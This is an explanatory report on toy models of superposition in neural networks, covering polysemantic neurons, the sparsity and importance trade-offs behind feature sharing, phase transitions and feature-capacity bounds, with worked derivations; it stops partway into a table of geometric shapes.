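# Toy models of superposition: feature interference and representational capacity in small networks

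## What is a toy model of superposition?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network, trained on artificial data, that researchers use to study superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called its activations, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. Many properties of the input ("this text is in French", "there is a wheel here") seem to correspond to directions in the space of such lists. When a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so reading off one property also picks up a little of the others. Because researchers invent the properties in a toy model, they can check which ones the network represents, along which directions, and how much they interfere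 with one another.

The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does from its weights and activations.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Work on toy models of superposition began with a puzzle about neurons, the individual units of a layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went through the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Many neurons responded to one recognizable feature, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. Others were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated features. The neuron labelled 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no visual trait in common.

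In the same network, a middle-to-late layer has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car neuron, because its incoming weights spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them in again, so the mixing is hard to explain as a difficulty in telling cars and dogs apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

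Language models also have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Neurons with one clear meaning are not the norm in larger models either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. A failed explanation does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, since the neuron may track one concept that is hard to put into words. Polysemanticity is a serious obstacle to understanding a network from its weights, because if two connected neurons have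 five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

### Features, directions and interference

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that introduced the subject's standard model. A feature might be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat", even though it looks like a mixture. It might be any property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network had found before any chemist did. They settled loosely on a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "mentions a dog". Features in a toy model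 are easy to identify because each one is a coordinate of the artificial input.

A feature direction is the vector along which a layer writes a feature. Suppose features with values f₁, f₂, … have directions w₁, w₂, …. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the layer's activation vector h is approximately their weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The classic illustration of the linear representation hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction. The features may be very complicated functions of the pixels or the text, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues argue that this format is practical because each neuron in the next layer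 begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that all do. Some models contain counterexamples to the strong version, but superposition requires only the weak one, applied to the features in question.

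Sparsity measures how rarely a feature is active. Most words in a body of text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, so a feature for him would be very sparse. If p is the probability that a feature is active, a lower p means greater sparsity.

Interference is the false signal that one active feature produces in the reading of another. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the reading of a feature is the dot product of its direction with the activations. If feature 2 is active with value 1 and feature 1 is absent, the activations are (0.6, 0.8), and the reading for feature 1 is 0.6 instead of 0. If the two directions were at right angles, the reading would be 0.

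Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be read. In Shi and colleagues' precise definition, each feature's direction must have a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single readout (a map from activations back to feature values) must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Their smallest example has two features and one dimension. Feature 1 points along +1 and feature 2 along −1 (an antipodal pair), so the layer's one activation is h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), independently of the other. The readout uses the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. This readout is exact unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and it returns zero for both.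 If each feature is on with probability 0.05, that happens on one input in 400, and the readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best purely linear readout accounts for 50%, however rare the features are, so whether the features can still be read depends on the kind of readout used.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as a second two-feature example from Shi and colleagues shows, this time with two dimensions. If feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation becomes 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second's becomes 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. Both neurons now respond to both features, so a researcher who inspected them one at a time would record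 two polysemantic neurons. But the features are not in superposition, because the dot product of their directions is still zero. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 therefore recovers f₁ exactly.

A rotation like this is also much easier to deal with, because once it is found, undoing it gives one feature per neuron. No rotation can do that for a layer with more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes research on "disentangling" representations for addressing the easy case, since its methods usually assume that there are only a few important variables, fewer than the number of dimensions.

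Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found this in language models where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out. Their explanation uses an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gives the correct word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the probability is always 1/2 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

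Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them, probably a good one in many cases. To show that superposition occurs, researchers need a network whose features they know beforehand.

### The model step by step

Elhage and colleagues built a small network that compresses n feature values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct them.

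The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. (In the original paper, S is the probability of zero, so p = 1 − S.) In the basic version, the features are independent and share the same p. The uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, as noted in the paper, and a power law would have been just as natural.

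The encoder is a matrix W with m rows and n columns, and the hidden activations are

h = Wx.

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. This definition assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the model cannot test it.

The output is an estimate x′ of the original input:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network uses the same direction to encode and decode each feature. This makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b is a list of n adjustable constants. If a feature has no direction of its own, a positive bias lets the network output the feature's average value, which is the best available estimate. If a feature does have a direction, a negative bias can push small false signals below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

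The training loss is the squared error, summed over inputs and features, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Importance represents how much more some features matter to a task than others. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful to a network that must tell dog breeds apart.

After training, the useful object to look at is WᵀW, a table with one row and one column per feature. Substituting h = Wx into the output gives, for feature i,

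x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The diagonal entry ‖Wᵢ‖² of WᵀW is the squared length of feature i's direction. It is near 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it does not. The off-diagonal entry Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the interference between features i and j. WᵀW is more useful to inspect than W because rotating all the hidden directions together changes W but leaves WᵀW and the network's behaviour the same. This rotation is possible because the basic model has no ReLU on its hidden layer, so no hidden axis is special and the hidden dimensions are not really neurons. Elhage and colleagues study polysemantic neurons in variants that do have a hidden ReLU.

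### Five features in two dimensions

The first demonstration uses n = 5 features of differing importance and m = 2 dimensions. When the features are dense, meaning always active, the network represents the two most important features at right angles, each in its own dimension, and does not represent the other three. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method for compressing data, would give roughly the same result.

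At p = 0.2 the result changes. The network now represents four features, as two antipodal pairs, and drops only the least important. If one numbers the features so that partners stand next to each other and rounds the lengths to 1, WᵀW looks like this:

```
 1  -1   0   0   0
-1   1   0   0   0
 0   0   1  -1   0
 0   0  -1   1   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

The four ones on the diagonal mean that the model represents four features in two dimensions. Each −1 is interference between a pair of features. Because it is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero when only one of the two is active.

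At p = 0.1 all five features have directions, arranged as a regular pentagon. Again taking the lengths as 1, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of about 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of about −0.81. So when a single feature is active at full strength, two of the absent features get a reading of about −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the other two get a false reading of about 0.31, which it leaves unchanged. A bias of about −0.31 would remove these false readings, but it would also lower the reading of the active feature.

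Without the final ReLU, the same network never represents more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced the basic results with their own code, working from a description in an early draft, so a programming error is unlikely to explain them. The next section explains why rarer features are more likely to share dimensions.

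### What a toy model offers

The pentagon network has ten weights and five biases, so a reader can check every one. Training takes so little compute that Elhage and colleagues could train 1,000 copies of some of their small networks and keep the one with the lowest loss, which helps distinguish optimal solutions from the results of an unlucky run. Most importantly, the features are known, so Elhage and colleagues describe superposition in these networks as "ground truth", meaning that it is a fact about how the networks work rather than just a useful way of describing them afterwards.

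In a toy model, one can test a method for finding features by counting how many it got right. Bricken and colleagues could not do this for their 512-neuron layer, because they had to estimate its features from 8 billion samples of its activations. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and reported finding no satisfactory single measure of whether the method was working.

A drawback of toy models is that the researcher decides in advance what the features are and how they behave. Real features may not be independent, equally rare or even linear. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition itself, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, would probably carry over, but they were much less sure about the geometry.

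The mathematics behind toy models of superposition comes from sparse coding and compressed sensing, which are older than the models. Sparse coding represents each data point as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images in the 1990s, and Arora and colleagues used it in 2018 to split the vectors of ambiguous words into their separate senses. Compressed sensing is the study of when a long, mostly zero list of numbers can be recovered from a much shorter list of measurements. Elhage and colleagues note two differences between compressed sensing and their toy model. Compressed sensing may use a powerful optimisation procedure to recover the list, while the toy model has only one linear map and a ReLU. Compressed sensing also needs a measurement matrix suited to recovering the whole list, while the toy model learns its matrix and may drop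 some features to represent the rest better.

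## When does a small network share dimensions between features?

A small network shares dimensions between features when representing an extra feature reduces error by more than the added interference increases it. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) calls these two effects feature benefit and interference. Each is a separate term in the training loss, and the output ReLU changes how much interference adds to the loss.

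### Why a linear model keeps only m features

Take the ReLU off the model, so that the output is x′ = WᵀWx + b. Suppose that the features are independent, equally important and equally variable, and that the bias corrects for their averages. The expected loss is then proportional to

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature adds 1 to the left-hand sum if it has no direction and 0 if its direction has length 1, so this sum measures the missing feature benefit. The right-hand sum measures interference. Elhage and colleagues adapted this way of splitting the loss from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on how linear networks learn.

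With two features and one dimension, W = [1, 0] represents feature 1, drops feature 2, and has a loss of 1. The antipodal code W = [1, −1] represents both features, but interference gives it a loss of 2. Shortening both directions to about 0.71 lowers the interference term to 0.5 but adds 0.5 for reconstructing the features too weakly, so the loss is again 1. No W has a loss below 1. A linear model reconstructs every input perfectly only if WᵀW is the identity matrix. With n features and m < n dimensions, W maps at least n − m independent input directions to zero, and each adds at least 1 to the loss.

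For W = [cos θ, sin θ], the weighted loss is I₁ sin²θ + I₂ cos²θ, where I₁ and I₂ are the importances of the two features. If they are equally important, the loss is the same for every θ. If feature 1 is more important, the loss is smallest at θ = 0, where feature 1 has the whole dimension. Similarly, a larger linear model with m hidden dimensions gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and drops the rest.

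Sparsity does not change the best W for a linear model of this kind. Making all the features rarer changes their common variance, which only multiplies the whole loss by a constant.

### How a ReLU makes some interference free

The ReLU model has no equally simple formula, because the effect of the ReLU depends on which features are active together. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the loss by the number of active features:

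L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ.

Lₖ is the sum of the average losses over every possible set of k active features. As p falls, the L₀ and L₁ terms come to dominate the loss. The network in the previous section arranged five features in a pentagon at p = 0.1. With those values, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have one, and only 8% have two or more (author's arithmetic).

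L₀ is the loss on an empty input. It is simply a penalty on positive biases, since a positive bias makes the network report a feature that is absent. L₁ contains both of the opposed terms:

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² dx + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ∫₀¹ ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bⱼ)² dx.

The left-hand sum is the error on the active feature i, and the right-hand sum is the error from false readings of the inactive features j. In the linear model, a false reading of −0.8 adds as much error as one of +0.8. In the ReLU model with zero bias, the ReLU removes negative false readings, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. A positive overlap c still adds an error of c²/3.

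With a negative bias, small positive overlaps also cause no error. The bias lowers the active feature's output too, but longer directions can partly make up for this. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) finds that the best balance for a regular pentagon, when every input has exactly one active feature, is directions of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282.

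The following figures are this report's own calculations from these values. The overlap between neighbouring directions is 1.170² × cos 72°, or about 0.42. With the bias, an active feature causes no false reading in its neighbours until it exceeds two thirds of its full strength, and at full strength the false reading is 0.14 instead of 0.42. However, the network then misses an active feature when its value is below about 0.21, and it outputs 1.09 for a value of 1.

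Interference does more harm in the terms from L₂ onwards, where several features are active. Their false readings can add up, and negative interference can reduce an active feature's own reading. Elhage and colleagues observe that in trained networks, each feature often overlaps with only a small group of others. This makes both problems rarer and L₁ a better guide to the whole loss.

### A worked example: two features in one dimension

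The trade-off can be calculated exactly for two equally important features and one dimension. The derivation below is this report's own and compares only two codes, where a code assigns a direction to each feature. As before, an active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so each feature has mean p/2 and mean square p/3.

The dedicated code gives the dimension to feature 1, with W = [1, 0], and uses a bias of p/2 to output the mean of feature 2. It reproduces feature 1 exactly. Its loss is the variance of feature 2:

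p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The antipodal code is W = [1, −1] with zero bias. Its outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exact when at most one feature is active. Both features are active with probability p². When they are and x₁ is larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, which are both too low by x₂. The total squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value.

The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has density 2(1 − t), so its mean square is

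∫₀¹ 2(1 − t)t² dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6,

and the loss of the antipodal code is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Sharing a dimension gives a lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the antipodal code's loss is 0.0033 and the dedicated code's is 0.0308, more than nine times as high.

The antipodal code is still not optimal. At p = 0.1, lengthening both of its directions by 0.7% lowers its loss from 0.00333 to 0.00332, because the extra length recovers a little of the feature values lost when both features are active.

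The 4/7 threshold also changes with the values features can take and with what the network outputs for a dropped feature. Shi and colleagues make a similar comparison for features that are either 0 or 1. The antipodal code has a loss of 2p², while a code that drops one feature and outputs zero for it has a loss of p, so sharing is better below p = 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3 (author's arithmetic). The contrast between p and p² remains in these cases, because dropping a feature causes errors whenever it is active, while an antipodal pair causes errors only when both of its features are. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses this contrast to show that m orthogonal features are never optimal when features are independent and rare enough, because pairing one more feature with an existing one always lowers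 the loss.

### Ignored, shared or dedicated

When features differ in importance, the network can ignore a feature, have it share a dimension, or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in a phase diagram, like the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. They again used two features and one dimension. They held one feature's importance at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p for both features from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest.

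They also drew a theoretical version by calculating the loss of three codes, W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1], and marking the lowest at each point. The worked example above extends easily to this case. If the second feature has importance I, the antipodal code loses (1 + I)p²/6, dropping the second feature loses I(p/3 − p²/4), and dropping the first loses p/3 − p²/4. Comparing the three gives these boundaries (author's arithmetic):

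| p | Second feature ignored if its importance is below | Second feature dedicated if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 37.5 |

The features share the dimension when importance falls between the two boundaries. Above p = 4/7 there is no such interval, and the more important feature gets the whole dimension. The interval widens as the features become rarer, and at p = 0.1 it contains every importance value that Elhage and colleagues tried.

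The boundaries are sharp because the code with the lower loss switches abruptly between W = [1, 0] and W = [1, −1], with no gradual change connecting them in this comparison. The lowest achievable loss is continuous across each boundary, but its slope jumps, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. The trained models showed a similar change.

The theoretical diagrams compare only a chosen list of candidate codes, so they can miss a better code that isn't on the list. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four codes, including two different ways of forming an antipodal pair, but left out the code in which all three features share the plane. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind avoided this problem for two features in one dimension by calculating the expected loss exactly for every possible W, though in a model without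 biases. He replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs for which its argument is positive.

McGrath's loss surface confirmed the general picture, but the best weights often differ somewhat from exact 1s and −1s. In places they change smoothly with p, which explains a blurred patch where the three regions of the trained diagram meet. He also found a regime that the three candidate codes don't cover. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about W = [0.71, 0.71]. He called this the "confused feature" regime because the network outputs roughly the average of the two features for both.

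The missing bias is probably related to this. Without a bias, a network that drops a feature must output zero for it, which gives a loss of p/3. For equally important features, the confused code has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The dedicated code has the same loss if it has a bias that lets it output the mean (author's arithmetic). So the confused code's advantage over the dedicated code in McGrath's model disappears when the bias is restored.

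In larger toy models, the least important features share dimensions first. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When features were dense, the networks kept the five most important, as a linear model would. As p fell, the less important features began to share dimensions, and the most important did so last. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

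### A condition on kurtosis

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, obtained an exact condition for sharing by changing the task. Their network does not reconstruct its input. It has to compute a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, the network adds up the results and a bias, and training minimises the squared error of the total. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under these assumptions the expected loss, with the best bias, is

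(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

These are again feature benefit and interference, but the benefit term has a new factor. κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴ for a feature with this mean and variance. It is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. Interference adds products xᵢxⱼ to the output, and these are zero unless both features are active. High kurtosis therefore makes interference matter less relative to feature benefit.

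The critical value can be derived from the case of two features, one neuron and v₁ = v₂ = 1 (author's arithmetic). A dedicated code represents one feature perfectly and has a loss of κ − 1. If both features instead have directions of squared length s, the loss is 2(κ − 1)(s − 1)² + 4s². This is smallest at s = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where it equals 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). That minimum is less than κ − 1 exactly when κ > 3.

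Scherlis and colleagues proved the general result by treating the layer's dimensions as a limited resource. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension dedicated to it, from 0 to 1. The best allocation depends on how much the loss falls when a feature's capacity increases slightly. When kurtosis is above 3, each increase lowers the loss by less than the last, so the best allocation spreads capacity across features, and moderately important features can receive fractions of a dimension. When kurtosis is below 3, each increase lowers the loss by more than the last, so the most important features get a whole dimension each and the others get none. At exactly 3, if features are equally important, any allocation that uses all the dimensions is equally good.

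A network with three neurons might have to represent six features, five of them with importance 1. At a kurtosis of 18, the paper's formulas imply that the sixth feature gets no capacity if its importance is below 0.18, a full dimension if it is above 2.13, and a fraction of a dimension in between (this report's calculation). At a kurtosis of 3, both boundaries are at 1, so the feature goes directly from ignored to fully represented as its importance passes that of the others.

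Sparsity matters because it raises kurtosis. If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). A kurtosis of 18 corresponds to p = 0.1, and the condition κ > 3 to p < 0.6. That is close to the 4/7 of the ReLU example, but the task and features differ, so the similarity is weak evidence of a connection. Shi and colleagues likewise caution against applying the threshold to another model without specifying the moment, the centring and the objective. The condition also describes the optimum of the quadratic loss, which training might not reach.

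Scherlis and colleagues checked whether the general pattern depends on the quadratic activation. They trained their model and the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (the GeLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU). In their own model, with every activation, features jumped sharply between being ignored and having a dedicated dimension at low kurtosis, and passed more smoothly through sharing at high kurtosis. In the reconstruction model, features had a capacity close to one half over a large part of the diagram, as they would in antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature sometimes shared a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions, or in the quadratic model. The three outcomes look fairly robust, but the boundaries between them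 depend on the task, the activation function and how far the features outnumber the dimensions.

### Training can stop at a worse code

Apart from experiments that trained networks to check, the results so far identify the code with the lowest loss. Gradient descent may settle on a different code, depending on the starting weights. McGrath found that even with a single hidden dimension, some combinations of sparsity and importance give two separate minima. Near a phase change, a much smaller region of starting weights can lead to the better minimum than to the worse one.

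Chen and colleagues studied this problem for six features in two dimensions, in the limiting case where every input has exactly one active feature. They derived a formula for the loss and proved that several regular polygons are critical points. A critical point is a set of weights where the loss has zero slope, so training slows near it even if lower losses exist elsewhere. The square represents four features as two antipodal pairs, ignores the other two, and has a loss of 0.111 (calculated here from their formula). The pentagon ignores one feature and has a loss of 0.0687, or 0.0618 if a positive bias outputs that feature's mean. The hexagon represents all six features and has a loss of 0.0482.

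The researchers then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights on small batches of data. One set of experiments used 1,000 training examples and started with weights close to a square. The loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly, and went flat again, and the plateaus matched the values calculated for the critical points. In one sequence the network went from a square to a pentagon, then learned to output the mean of the remaining feature. A second set of 400 runs, with more varied starting weights, also spent most of its time at such plateaus.

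Chen and colleagues did not see a pentagon turn into a hexagon in any of these runs, although the hexagon's loss is 22% lower than the best pentagon's. They allow that the change might occur with a small probability at each step. The runs show that training can stay for a long time at a code that represents fewer features than the optimum. They don't measure how often ordinary training ends in a pentagon, because Chen and colleagues chose the square as a starting point to make transitions easy to see.

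The hexagon does win under a different kind of learning. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it on the data, instead of moving a single set of weights downhill. For N training examples, the probability concentrates on codes that make

N × (loss) + λ log N

small, up to terms that vary little with N. The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, which goes up and down with the squared error. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity, in the sense of how precisely the weights must be set. A pentagon leaves the ignored feature's two weights and its bias largely free, and a hexagon pins all three down, which raises λ from 7 to 8.5. With few examples, the simplicity of the pentagon counts for more. With many, the lower loss of the hexagon does, because N grows faster than log N.

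The theory predicts the switch at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian distribution for ten data sets at each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700. Bayesian learning and training both tend to move from simple codes with a high loss to complex codes with a low one. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that for every sudden change during training, a Bayesian transition exists between the same two codes. Their analysis supports this for most of the changes they observed and is inconclusive for two. The converse fails in their experiments, since the Bayesian switch from pentagon to hexagon had no counterpart in training.

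The term "phase transition" refers to three different events in this literature. The best code can change as features become rarer or more important, the Bayesian posterior can shift as data accumulate, and a network can jump from one code to another during training. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### From partial to full representation

Networks with thousands of features show a more regular pattern. Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU model with 10,000 equally important, equally rare features, an average of 50 of which were active in each input, and varied the number of dimensions m. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. Some had directions with a length of order 1, and the rest had directions of almost no length. As m grew, the network represented more of the features, until at a critical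 width it represented them all, which they call a transition from partial to full representation. Narrow networks were also in superposition, since they always represented more features than they had dimensions.

The explanation is again a balance between benefit and interference. Ignoring a feature costs the same whatever the width of the network. Representing it brings interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the directions get more room. Setting the two costs against each other gives a critical width of roughly

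m* ~ E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, E log(n/E) is about 265, which has to be multiplied by an unknown constant of order 1 (author's arithmetic). When Guo and colleagues varied E, the critical widths of trained networks followed the formula well. On the narrow side of the transition the loss comes mostly from ignored features and falls slowly with width. On the wide side it comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/m.

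In this transition, the fraction of features represented rises smoothly to 1. This is consistent with the abrupt boundaries of the two-feature phase diagram because the two results measure different things. Below the critical width, an individual feature still tends to be either represented or not, but with 10,000 features the network can add them a few at a time, so the total changes gradually.

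Guo and colleagues also compared trained networks with a predicted optimum, and found much closer agreement than the pentagons of Chen and colleagues might suggest. They assumed that all represented features have directions of equal length, treated interference as Gaussian noise, and calculated the number of represented features that minimises the loss. This number closely matched the one that training produced, although the theory slightly overestimated the loss in wide networks. The comparison doesn't rule out a better code outside the family they considered, but it suggests that training is less likely to get stuck at a poor number of features when there are many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues similarly found, at a much smaller scale, that networks with two hidden dimensions were a lot harder to train well than networks with three.

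Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so Guo and colleagues also tested features whose probability falls as a power of their rank. Networks represented the common features first and the rare ones last. They had to be wider to represent every feature than when all features were equally common, because ignoring the rarest features adds the least to the loss. But for the same average number of active features, the loss was lower, since the common features took up more of the dimensions and were subject to less interference.

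## How many features fit in a layer, and how are they arranged?

The number of features that can fit in a layer depends on how many are active at once, how much error is acceptable, and what kind of readout recovers them. However many features fit, the fractions of a dimension that each has to itself add up to at most m, the number of dimensions.

### Feature capacity

Elhage and colleagues define this fraction for feature i as

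Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up the squared projections of all the directions onto that feature's direction, so it grows when other features overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues call Cᵢ the feature's dimensionality, while Scherlis and colleagues call it capacity and write it as ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². The two formulas give the same number, as Shi and colleagues point out, because multiplying the top and bottom of the first by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives the second.

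A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is the squared correlation between the feature and its linear reading, before any ReLU. In an antipodal pair, half the variance of each reading comes from the other feature.

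In a pentagon of unit directions, each one has an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.309 with two of the others and cos 144° ≈ −0.809 with the remaining two. The squares are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is

1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5,

and each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 2/5. The five capacities add up to 2, which is the number of dimensions.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof that the total can never exceed m. Let F = WWᵀ, an m-by-m matrix called the frame operator. The denominator of the second formula, Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², equals WᵢᵀFWᵢ. Now define the leverage of feature i as

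hᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ.

The leverages always add up to m, because their sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀF⁻¹W, which equals the trace of F⁻¹WWᵀ, the m-by-m identity matrix. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives

‖Wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ).

Dividing both sides by WᵢᵀFWᵢ gives Cᵢ ≤ hᵢ. Since the leverages hᵢ sum to m, the capacities sum to at most m. If the directions span fewer than m dimensions, F has no inverse, but the same argument with a pseudo-inverse shows that the capacities sum to at most the number of dimensions spanned.

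A layer whose features are badly arranged leaves some of its capacity unused. Two unit directions 60 degrees apart in a plane have capacities of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 each, so they use 1.6 of the two dimensions. If all n directions are identical, each feature has a capacity of 1/n and the total is 1.

Capacity squares the overlaps between directions, so it does not depend on their sign, and two layers with identical capacities can have very different errors. For example, three unit directions at 120 degrees to one another have capacities of 2/3 and overlaps of −1/2, and a ReLU removes the false readings when only one feature is active. Reversing one of the directions leaves every capacity at 2/3 but changes two of the three overlaps to +1/2. These overlaps produce positive false readings, which the ReLU does not remove.

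### The shapes in a 30-dimensional layer

Elhage and colleagues used this measure to study networks with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions. All features in a network were equally important and equally rare, and they varied this rarity between networks. They first calculated a single average for each network, m / Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖². Since ‖Wᵢ‖² is near 1 for represented features and near 0 for ignored ones, this is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature.

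As the features become rarer, this average falls unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At the first plateau, the network represents as many features as it has dimensions. At the second, it arranges its features in antipodal pairs, and it keeps this arrangement over a wide range of sparsities. The values of n and m matter little as long as n is much larger than m, and doubling m doubles the number of features represented.

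The capacities of individual features show more structure. Many of them cluster at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponds to a geometric shape whose corners are the tips of the feature directions:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Positive overlaps per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
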